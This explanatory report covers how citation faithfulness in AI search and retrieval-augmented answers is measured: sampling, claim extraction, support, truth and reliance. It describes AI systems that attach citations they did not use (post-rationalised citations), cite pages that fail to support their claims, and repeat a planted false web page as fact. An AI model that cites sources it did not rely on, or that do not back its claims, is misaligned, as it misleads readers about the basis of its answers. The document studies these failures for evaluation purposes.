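# Measuring citation faithfulness in AI answers: sampling, labelling and alerts

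## Grounded answers and their citations

A grounded answer is one that a language model writes from documents it was given or found by searching, and it usually includes citations. Grounded answers appear in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in the AI Overviews above Google's search results, and in the assistants that companies run over their own files. People now commonly use such answers to look things up. According to Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search.

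A citation is typically a number or link at the end of a sentence, and a reader takes it to mean that the source backs the sentence. Citation faithfulness is how well cited sources support the claims attached to them, though some researchers use the term more strictly, to mean whether the model actually drew on the source. A claim is a single factual statement that a person can check by itself. A source supports a claim if someone reading only that source would agree that it makes the same statement.

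Consider an invented answer about a museum. It is one fluent sentence containing four statements, and it cites three web pages.

| Statement in the answer | Cited | What a reader finds there |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1987 | Source 1 | The year 1987 |
| It draws 400,000 visitors a year | Source 2 | 400,000 visitors, for 2019 only |
| It is free on Sundays | Sources 1 and 3 | Source 1: free entry on the first Sunday of each month. Source 3: a dead link |
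| It is worth half a day | None | Nothing to open |

### From question to citation

The provider is the company whose model and search system together produce the answer. These systems go through several steps between receiving the question and displaying a citation, and an error can occur at any of them.

A model either searches the web or answers from what it learned in training, and models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. A model can also write a web address from memory, which is one way invented citations appear, but Amani and colleagues report that only 1 to 2% of citations had invented addresses.

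If the model searches, it rewrites the question as one or more search queries. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) captured these queries from the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser, running 80 questions 20 times each. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the query never matched the user's wording, and in about 70% of runs on Chinese questions ChatGPT searched only in English. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4 Thinking issued nearly 12 queries per answer over about three rounds. A rewritten query can lose a condition. For example, someone who asks about a museum's free Sundays this year may get pages about an earlier year or a museum with a similar name. The citation will then accurately support a claim that doesn't answer the user's question.

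The search returns candidate pages, and the answer cites a minority of them. With GPT-5.5 Instant, Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 main candidates and 6.5 cited pages per answer. Poor sources enter at this stage. *Curated retrieval* restricts the search to sources that people chose beforehand. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) compares it with open search in a government-funded service built to answer the public's questions about the EU before a referendum. Experts who reviewed the open-search answers objected to a cited source in over a third of them, nearly always because they did not trust the source or found it irrelevant. An untrustworthy page may still support the sentence that cites it, so source quality needs its own measure.

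Many systems then cut documents into passages and give the model only the best ones. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. (TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a long-running series of evaluations under the US standards institute NIST; "retrieval augmented generation" means writing from retrieved documents.) Two search methods each fetch their top 1,000 results, a formula merges the two rankings, two further models reorder the merged list, and the top 100 passages go forward. The passages come from a window that slides along each document, so a cut can separate related details. In the museum case, the heading "2019" might end up in one passage and the figure of 400,000 in the next, and a model that received only the second would have no year to report.

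The model then writes the answer by combining the passages with what it retains from training. In doing so, it can shorten "the first Sunday of each month" to "Sundays", or add an opinion about half a day that has no identifiable source. Amani and colleagues split answers into claims and checked each against the pages the search had returned. At least 15 to 20% of claims had no support in any of those pages. These unsupported claims also scored worst for factual accuracy, at 2.84 out of 5, against 3.47 in ChatGPT for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

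Last, the system attaches the citations. Some systems write the marker along with the sentence, and others finish the text and then look for a source that fits. Even when the marker comes with the sentence, the two may be less closely related than they appear. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same short factual question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones changed how likely the model was to start a citation. That likelihood depended a lot on whether a name in the question matched a name in the document, while the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. The study tested one small model on single-fact questions, so it is weak evidence about commercial systems, but it gives a mechanism by which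 a correct sentence could get the wrong source.

Wrong attachment is common. Amani and colleagues found that the citation directly after a claim supported it in roughly 30 to 46% of cases, depending on the platform. A substantial further share of claims were supported by a different citation in the same answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14 to 53% of claims were supported by a page that the search returned but the answer did not cite. Language models assigned these labels by reading scraped pages, with 93% agreement with people on a sample, so the exact shares deserve some caution. Still, much of the text that looks unsupported has support somewhere in the system's search results, and a provider would fix that differently from a fabrication.

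### Closed collections and the open web

To check a citation fairly, an evaluator needs the text that the model was given. That text can be available in a closed setting, such as a company's assistant that answers from the company's own documents. In the TREC track, participants answer 105 queries from a fixed collection, in at most 400 words each, and cite the identifiers of the passages meant to support each sentence. An assessor then compares the sentence with the cited passages. In one of the track's tasks, all participants receive the same ranked list of passages, so differences in retrieval don't affect the evaluation of how they write answers and attach citations. A company can check its own assistant the same way if it stores the passages themselves and not just the file names, since people may edit the files later.

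On the open web, the evaluator usually has only a cited page's address and must fetch the page afterwards. By then the publisher may have changed, moved or removed it. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that Gemini links some of its sources through a redirect service, and that once a redirect expires, only the website can be identified. Even if the evaluator fetches the page promptly, the model may have worked from a short extract, in which case an evaluator who reads the whole page is judging a different text. In the ChatGPT data of Jiang and colleagues, about 83% of the extracts that came with cited pages were shorter than 500 characters.

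Asking the question again does not recover the original evidence either. With GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the candidate addresses for a given question turned up in only one of the 20 runs. On average, two runs of the same question shared about 29% of their combined distinct addresses. An open-web evaluator should therefore save the answer and fetch its cited pages at once, and treat a repeat run as a new answer.

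How often answers include citations also varies widely between services. *What Drives AI Citations?* followed 651 queries over 90 days in 2026 and found no citation in 31% of ChatGPT's answers, 16% of Gemini's and 96% of Perplexity's. A failure rate computed over citations leaves out all of these answers.

In a closed collection, an evaluator can open the stored text of source 3 and check whether it supports the museum answer's claim of free entry on Sundays. On the open web, the dead link prevents that check, and the evaluator can't tell whether the page once existed or the address was made up.

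### What readers do with citations

Readers mostly do not open the cited pages, so they miss many of these errors that they would otherwise catch. The best behavioural evidence comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, in which Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The 1% may be slightly low because the researchers collected the overviews weeks later, in April, and counted only the first three cited sources.

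Shi and colleagues found something similar for ChatGPT in US desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025. A visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Many of those ChatGPT sessions involved no web search and had no sources to open, so the 5.4% doesn't measure how often people check citations. Smaller studies avoid that problem. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania had 12 students use nine systems and judge the accuracy of the answers, which ought to encourage checking. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references but clicked them only about 12% of the time. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) reports that 52% of survey respondents never or rarely clicked the sources in a company's internal human-resources tool.

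People describe themselves as more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users, and 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. This is compatible with few clicks on citations, because the most common method was to look for more information online, which would not register as a citation click.

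The evidence is mixed on whether unopened citations make people trust an answer more. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one, or five. Some were given Google's top results for the text of the answer, and others were given random links from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so the first citation accounted for most of the increase. Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. The paper's regression implies that a random link still added a small amount of trust compared with no link, about 0.13 points, but the paper doesn't test this difference separately. Participants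 checked citations in 9.77% of the answers that had them, where "checking" meant only moving the mouse over the citation number to see the address.

In a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) found that reference links raised trust in AI search results, and that broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect reached significance on only three of nine topics. Perhaps a random link looks wrong at a glance, as in the trial by Ding and colleagues, while a broken one looks fine until someone clicks it.

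Evidence that the number of citations matters comes mainly from Search Arena, a public website where a user puts a question to two anonymous search-equipped models and votes for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe gathering 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning the vote, and found that answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, they also fetched the cited pages and had a language model label each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly the same association with winning (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27), while contradicting citations had no significant association. Miroyan and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and that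 answers with many citations may differ in other ways that voters like.

The main contrary evidence comes from an experiment by Warren and colleagues with 5,151 US adults, who each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, with or without labels showing its sources or the chatbot's confidence. The labels had small effects, often indistinguishable from showing no label. A static screenshot is a poor substitute for a working citation, so this result does not overturn the other findings, but it suggests that citations don't always persuade readers. The experiment's accuracy ratings are less prominent but seem more important. On a five-point scale, people rated the correct answers 3.78 for accuracy and the incorrect ones 3.63, although one of the incorrect answers recommended about five times the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. Citations are therefore worth measuring mainly because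 readers rarely open them and are poor at spotting errors unaided, and less because citations persuade.

Before measuring citation faithfulness, an evaluator has to make four decisions. The first is what counts as a claim. The museum sentence could be one claim or four, and the two sources for "free on Sundays" might count separately. The second is which labels to use, since a visitor figure that holds only for 2019 is neither plainly right nor plainly wrong, and a dead link is a different kind of problem. The third is which queries to ask, because a service that does well on museums may do badly on medicines. The fourth is what change in the failure rate matters. Someone needs to decide beforehand whether a rise from 8% one month to 10% the next is noise or a reason to act.

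## Supported, true and actually used: three properties of a citation

All four decisions depend on what an evaluator wants to know about a citation. The evaluator may ask whether the source supports the claim, whether the claim is true, or whether the model relied on the source when it wrote the claim. Ideally, the model reads a correct page, repeats what it finds there and cites the page, so all three properties hold. But each can fail while others hold, as variations on the museum answer show.

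| What happened | Supported? | True? | Relied on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model read 1987 on a correct page, repeated it and cited the page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model knew 1987 from training, wrote it, then cited a page that agrees | Yes | Yes | No |
| The page gives 1987 by mistake, and the model copied it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The museum did open in 1987, but the cited page gives no date | No | Yes | No |
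| The page offers free entry on the first Sunday of each month, and the model wrote "free on Sundays" | No | No | Yes |

A reader who opens the cited page can't tell whether the date 1987 came from that page or from the model's training, because the answer and the page look the same either way.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) gives the usual definition of support, which it calls Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A statement *s* made at time *t* is attributable to *P*, the cited parts of some larger collection, if a generic reader would affirm "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* as of time *t*. The evaluator chooses how confident that reader has to be.

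Many sentences in an answer only make sense in context, so the full definition adds a step. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to name George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the chatbot answers "he was 25 years old". The evaluator rewrites this as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out", then applies the test to that sentence. If the meaning is too unclear to rewrite, the sentence fails.

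In this example, a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the sentence, even though the number 25 isn't in the paragraph. Support therefore allows some inference, and people can disagree about how much. In another example from Rashkin and colleagues, the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, and the source lists the three films' lengths separately. The reader has to add the lengths and know which films make up the trilogy.

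In their study, annotators first saw the answer without the source and decided whether they understood it. They then saw the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the answer. The order matters because people who can see the source tend to use it to make sense of an unclear answer. An answer failed if it left out important context or changed even a small detail. "Free on Sundays" would fail, and so would "400,000 visitors a year" if the source gave that figure only for 2019. Later schemes use more grades of support than yes or no.

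AIS deliberately does not assess whether a statement is true, and Rashkin and colleagues treat source quality as something to measure separately. This makes annotation feasible, because an annotator can compare two texts without knowing anything about Harrison. But a false statement passes whenever the source contains the same falsehood.

### Support without truth, and truth without support

As a test, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He based the ranking on an invented contest in South Dakota and put himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. The OECD incident record *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes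 the systems as citing his page as truth, so a support check would have passed those answers.

Conversely, correct answers often cite pages that don't fully support them. For the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi used one language model to judge whether each AI Overview was correct and another to judge whether the cited pages supported its sentences. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers written by Gemini 2 and 56% of those written by Gemini 3, although accuracy had improved. If about nine in ten Gemini 3 answers were correct, roughly half of all its overviews were correct but not fully supported by the pages they cited. The Decoder also reports Google's objection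 that the study has "serious holes". Still, a provider that tracked only accuracy would have recorded the upgrade as an improvement without seeing the change in citation support.

### Medical AI Overviews

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) provides the fullest evidence on how these properties relate in practice. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set in which physicians wrote a separate marking scheme for each question. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions.

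Agnoli and colleagues measured source quality with six standard criteria for health websites, such as whether a page names a qualified author and discloses its funding. The cited pages scored slightly lower than Google's top five ordinary results on four of the six. The overviews also cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD, and fewer academic and government sites.

A classifier checked 12,175 cited statements against the pages they cited and labelled 47.1% as supported. The classifier was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). One overview included an instruction for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages gave. Separately, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

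GPT-4.1 scored the content of the overviews against the physicians' marking schemes. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For some questions the physicians had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews on those questions made such a claim.

An overview's support rate had almost no relation to its combined score for accuracy and completeness, with a rank correlation of 0.01 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with citations (40.4% against 39.2%). Source quality was also only weakly related to the score, with a correlation of 0.10 for one set of criteria and −0.05 for the other.

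This result doesn't show that support and truth are unrelated. Of the accuracy points the overviews lost, 89% were for missing content, and a support check examines only what an answer includes. Overviews also averaged fewer than four checkable statements, and the classifier agreed with people on only 81% of a sample, so noise could easily have hidden a modest relation. On shorter questions, which are more like ordinary searches, the correlation was 0.06. Amani and colleagues, who scored individual claims rather than whole answers, found that unsupported claims were the least accurate. The safer reading is that a support rate can't replace a measure of medical quality.

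Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations for the missing relation. The pages may be out of date or depart from medical consensus. Gemini may write mostly from what it learned in training. Or it may write the answer first and then search for pages that agree with it. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, because that would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without search.

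### Citations added to a settled answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the model retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. A citation can meet the second condition and fail the third. The paper calls a citation post-rationalised if the model answers from memory and then finds a document to match. For example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany might cite a page that names Berlin as the capital, which would be a correct citation. It might equally cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there.

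Systems that finish the text before looking for sources post-rationalise by design. Wallat and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that writes citations along with its answer does so too. They tested Command R+, a model trained to write grounded answers, on real questions with five retrieved passages each. Their probe works by planting words:

1. The model answers a question and cites its sources. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answers Carl Weathers and cites passages 1 and 2.
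2. The researchers append the cited words, "Carl Weathers", to a passage that has nothing to do with them, such as one about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. They ask again and see whether the model now cites the Nixon passage for the same words.

The model cited the planted passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated question. The rate was 57% when the model had earlier judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the passage for something else. These rates cover only the 63 to 70% of cases in which the original words reappeared in the new answer.

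The researchers then gave the model only the planted passage, to check that the planted words did not give the answer away. The model reproduced the original words in 14 to 21% of cases, compared with 30 to 43% when given the passages it had first cited. The planted passages were therefore less informative than the real sources, though not useless. The paper's summary says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This overstates the result, because 57% is how often the model cited a doctored passage, not how often its citations of ordinary passages are unfaithful.

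Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe with a control that the original lacked. They ran the same passages with and without the planted words and took the difference:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | words not planted)

They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 500 questions from each of four datasets, and required exactly one citation per sentence. For their main test, they took four words from a sentence in the model's answer and planted them in a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited. The control rate is zero by construction, because removing the words restores the original prompt and the model repeats its original answer. The model switched its citation to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on the three datasets based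 on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on the one based on other web text. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they planted four words in the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

The control matters most when the planted words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation of that passage counts, the rate without planting is 100%, because the researchers chose the passage for being cited. The rates of 79 to 90% with planting therefore don't show that the planted words led to the citations. Counting only citations on the matching sentence gives 10.6 to 19.7%.

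The format probably accounts for part of the gap between these rates and Command R+'s. Command R+ cited three passages per statement on average, so it could add the planted one and keep the rest. Qwen had room for only one citation, so it could cite the planted passage only by dropping the real source.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None of them improved in citation behaviour, and one was slightly worse on one dataset. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so the training did not bring a large gain, at least when the agents had to work from fixed passages.

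Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model instructed to answer from the passages may legitimately cite the passage once the words are in it. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result. Even when it does, the citation can change while the answer stays the same, so it is an unreliable record of where the answer came from. The probe can't measure what share of ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

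Van Dort and Heuss found similar evidence in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They identified components inside the model that influence whether it starts a citation, then adjusted their strength. Strengthening them by a fifth restored over 90% of missing citations and barely changed how often the answers were right. Weakening the components that citations depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. If citing can increase or decrease while the answer stays the same, the two may be partly separate processes. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not trace how the model produces the answer.

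### Removing or altering the source

A more direct way to test reliance is to remove the source and see whether the answer changes. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) did this in *Why Neighborhoods Matter* with systems that answer from a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things linked by their relations. Removing the cited items changed 68 to 80% of answers, depending on the system. Removing the same number of uncited items at random changed 31 to 53%, so the answers depended more on the cited items than on the uncited ones.

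But the systems evidently also used material that they visited and didn't cite. When the researchers left only the cited items in the graph, accuracy fell in every system, from 80% to 28% in one of them. The test covered only 25 questions, so the exact percentages could easily shift.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) also reports uncited influence. Researchers removed one news article at a time from the material for a forecast. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five percentage points, and in 23% of those the model's written reasoning did not change.

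In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) use such tests to label each document as cited and influential, cited without influence, uncited but influential, or neither. In their worked example, one cited source had little influence and seven uncited ones changed the output. However, they set the threshold for "influential" near the median for each question, so about half of the documents qualify almost automatically. They also skipped the removal test in their full run of 7,405 questions because it would have needed about 11 answers per question.

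Removal has two further weaknesses. The first is noise, so a single run before and after removal can mislead. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, saved complete search transcripts from GPT-5.4 and had the model write the final answer again from identical material. Its decision about whether to cite a given page changed 15% of the time. The second weakness is that the number of citations a page gets can depend on how it is written, as well as on the facts it supports. They also found that when two pages supported the same fact, rewriting one with headings and lists gave it about half a citation more per answer than rewriting it as plain prose. The choice of version had no clear effect on whether the answer cited the page at all, and the competing page kept about as many citations as before. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, so layout alone may not explain the gain.

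Removing a page can also miss that the model used it. If three pages give the date 1987, or the model learned it in training, the answer stays the same without the page the model took it from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) avoided this by choosing a number, often a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replacing it with a false one in every passage, and asking again. The model used the passages if it reported the false number, and what it learned in training if it repeated the original.

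Across six open models, 1.2 to 15.7% of claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of these claims carried a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims from memory rose from 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off. An early version of the procedure left the passages' titles unedited, so models could read the true date in a heading, which roughly doubled the measured share.

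Abbas and colleagues also report that automatic support checkers did no better than chance at telling memory claims from the rest. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. This explanation is sound for unaltered sources, where even a perfect checker would find a match, but it fits their own experiment less well. They had removed the original number from every passage, so the cited passages conflicted with the memory claims. A good checker should have detected the conflict, so the result is partly evidence that the checkers were weak.

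### Which property to monitor

Support is practical to measure because anyone with the answer and the source text can check it, and a second person can repeat the check. It is also what readers expect from a citation. Someone who opens the page and finds 1987 there has the confirmation they wanted, whether or not the model needed the page to answer. Scholars often look up a reference for a fact they already know, and readers don't consider the reference false for that reason.

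Wallat and colleagues take a stricter view. They argue that a model answering from memory should omit the citation or name its memory as the source, because otherwise a reader may trust the answer because of a document the model didn't use.

A more practical reason to care about reliance is that sources change. Suppose the museum ends free entry and updates its page. A model that answers from the page will report the new policy, while one that answers from memory will repeat the old policy and cite a page that now contradicts it. Before the update, both would have passed a support check. The altered-date experiment imitates this situation. When dates were changed by only two to five years, the edit closest to a real update, the two models tested kept the old date for 4.6% and 8.5% of claims.

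A good support check would still catch this failure once it happened, but a reliance test can reveal the risk beforehand. This is most useful to a company whose documents change often. The company can edit test copies of its policies and see which answers don't change to match. But the resulting rate is hard to track over time because it depends on the size of the edit, and higher reliance is not always better. The systems that repeated the hot-dog ranking relied too much on Germain's page. In about a quarter of the cases with Qwen2.5-14B, the output included the altered value but flagged the source as apparently wrong, which is arguably better than either trusting the page or ignoring it.

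Support is therefore the better property to monitor continuously. Truth should be measured separately on questions with known answers, and whoever runs the system should test reliance from time to time. An outside evaluator can measure support wherever the cited page opens, and truth where a reference answer or an expert is available. Outside evaluators mostly can't measure reliance in a consumer product, because the experiments need control over the passages the model receives. An evaluator who can supply documents directly to the model can run the altered-fact test, but this bypasses the provider's own search.

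Germain's page appears to be one exception. He invented the ranking on it, so a system that repeated the ranking had almost certainly taken it from his page. An evaluator could plant a made-up fact in the same way, but that would put false information on the web. The test would also show only that a system used a particular page once, not whether it needed the page it cites for an ordinary fact such as 1987.

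## What is counted: claims, sentences and citation pairs

An evaluator can count the museum answer as one sentence, four claims or four *citation pairs*. A citation pair is one claim and one source cited for it. The answer has as many pairs as claims because it cites two sources for free Sundays and none for the half-day visit.

The result depends on what is counted. The answer fails when it is scored as a single sentence, because its sources don't support everything in it, but one in four of its claims passes when each is scored separately.

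### What each unit hides

A rate over whole answers shows how often people receive an answer with an error in it. It doesn't show how many claims fail in each answer, and it tends to rise with length because a longer answer has more chances to fail.

The two rates can be far apart for the same system. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) had a language model split AI Overviews into claims, and two people checked its work on 100 overviews. Only 1.74% of the claims were badly extracted, but 15% of the overviews contained at least one of them. These were extraction errors, but the same arithmetic applies to citation failures. If errors occurred independently at rate *p*, an overview with *n* claims would contain at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an average of 13.8 claims per overview, that gives about 21.5%. The observed 15% was lower because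 some overviews had several errors.

Converting between the share of failed claims and the share of answers containing a failure requires knowing how failures cluster within answers. Suppose every answer has ten claims and half of the answers contain a failure. The share of failed claims could be as low as 5%, if each of those answers has one bad claim, or as high as 50%, if all of their claims are bad.

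Researchers sometimes mix up the units when they cite each other's results. SourceCheckup, by Wu and colleagues (2025), tested whether the web sources that language models cite for medical questions support what the models write. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, say it found that half or more of *responses* were not fully supported. Xu and colleagues, apparently describing the same evaluation, say that 50 to 90% of *response statements* were not fully supported. The first reading seems more likely, because *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, also describes SourceCheckup's result in terms of fully supported answers. If each response has ten statements, 50 to 90% of responses could be not fully supported even if only 5 to 9% of statements are not fully supported.

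Response-level measures can also use more than one threshold, to separate answers with one ungrounded claim from answers that are unsupported throughout. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, reports the share of responses with at least one claim that is true but not grounded in the agent's sources, the share with at least half of their claims ungrounded, and the share with no grounded claims.

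People who label whole texts may also apply the label too generously. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of machine-written summaries that people had labelled as faithful to a source document or not. One unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful. Five language models rated every sentence, and the study compared the human labels with each summary's average rating and its worst one. The human labels were closer to the average for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. Depending on the collection, all five models flagged a sentence in 2 to 40% of the summaries that people had passed. In a small sample checked by hand, 50 to 89% of the flagged sentences were real errors. Labelling cited answers is a different task, but an annotator who gives one label to a long answer could easily make the same mistake.

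Sentences are easier to judge, and software can find them reliably. But one sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts. In an example from DeCLaRe Lab's *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, someone asks where Barack Obama was born. The model gives both Hawaii and his date of birth, but cites a document that contains only the date, so the answer to the question is unsupported. An automatic judge may still label such a sentence "supported". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that statements with several parts tended to get that label on partial evidence when they weren't split.

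Splitting a sentence into atomic claims, which state one fact each, allows a date and a place to be checked separately. However, a claim-level rate does not show which citation was at fault when a claim has several, and it depends on how the answer is split. Counting citation pairs, each made up of a claim and one of its citations, identifies the faulty citation but leaves out every claim without a citation. A system could therefore improve its pair-level rate by citing sources only for the claims they most clearly support.

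### Turning an answer into claims

Evaluators commonly use a language model to extract the claims. Xu and colleagues used four steps, shown here on the museum answer:

1. Split compound sentences so that each unit contains one fact. The opening date and the visitor figure become separate claims.
2. Make each claim self-contained. "It is free on Sundays" becomes "The museum is free on Sundays", with the museum's full name if the answer gives it.
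3. Drop section headings, such as "Planning your visit".
4. Remove duplicates. If the answer repeats the opening date at the end, it counts once.

Each step can introduce errors. Splitting has no natural end point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence contains one claim about each state, but an extractor could also produce "California exists". Trivial claims like this are nearly always supported, so they raise the score. If an extractor added "the museum exists" and "the museum has visitors" to the museum list, the supported share would rise from one in four to three in six, although the answer would be no better.

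Metropolitansky and Larson used GPT-4o to run four claim-extraction methods on the same set of Microsoft Copilot answers. The number of claims ranged from 7,420 to 27,717, depending on the method. The smallest set covered only 56.1% of the checkable details in the original text, though 99.2% of its claims followed from that text. The largest set covered 92.2% of the details, but only 89.1% of its claims followed from the text. Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, produced a set between these two in size, which covered 87.6% of the details, and 99.0% of its claims followed from the text.

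Making a claim self-contained can change its meaning. In another of their examples, a podcast episode about electric vehicles features John Smith's support for government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but it leaves out electric vehicles and so is much broader. A source that supported the original sentence might not support the new claim. Claimify also drops ambiguous sentences when the context doesn't settle their meaning. This avoids guessing, but the count then omits some sentences that may mislead readers, so an evaluator should report how many were dropped.

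Deleting headings and duplicates carries smaller risks. A heading may contain the year for a figure below it. A repeated fact may have a different citation the second time, so deleting the repeat also removes that citation pair.

Xu and colleagues give the clearest picture of how these errors add up. Their two annotators checked all 1,379 claims that the model had extracted from the 100 overviews and noted any facts it had missed. They found 24 faulty claims: 12 that made no sense alone, 8 about a source instead of about the world, and 4 that contained more than one fact. No claim misreported the overview. But the model had missed 273 facts, and 62 of the 100 overviews had at least one missing. For the extractor, this gives:

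precision = correct claims ÷ extracted claims = 1,355 ÷ 1,379 = 98.26%

recall = correct claims ÷ (correct claims + missed facts) = 1,355 ÷ 1,628 = 83.23%

Facts missed during extraction can bias the measured rate of unsupported claims. The audit found that 11.0% of extracted claims were unsupported. The true rate is the same if the missed facts are unsupported equally often. It rises to about 12.8% if they are unsupported twice as often, and to about 26% if all of them are unsupported.

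Recall can be much higher on other material. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that a check of 410 claims from 15 responses found only three facts missing, a recall of about 99.3%. This small sample consisted of biographies and texts on science and geography. An evaluator therefore needs to validate the extractor on the kind of answer it will process, and to look for missing facts as well as bad claims.

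### Where precision and recall come from

Precision and recall are older measures from information retrieval. In April 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang, in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), adapted them to citations for an audit of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They used two measures because either one can mislead alone. An answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have well-supported sentences, but most of its citations would be useless. In the strict form, the measures are:

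citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Liu and colleagues counted each sentence as one statement because they found no clear linguistic definition of a claim. Thirty-four annotators assessed answers to 1,450 queries per system. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentences (precision). Both measures are necessary. YouChat's precision was 63.6% but its recall was only 11.1%, so someone who looked only at precision would not have known that most of its sentences lacked adequate citations.

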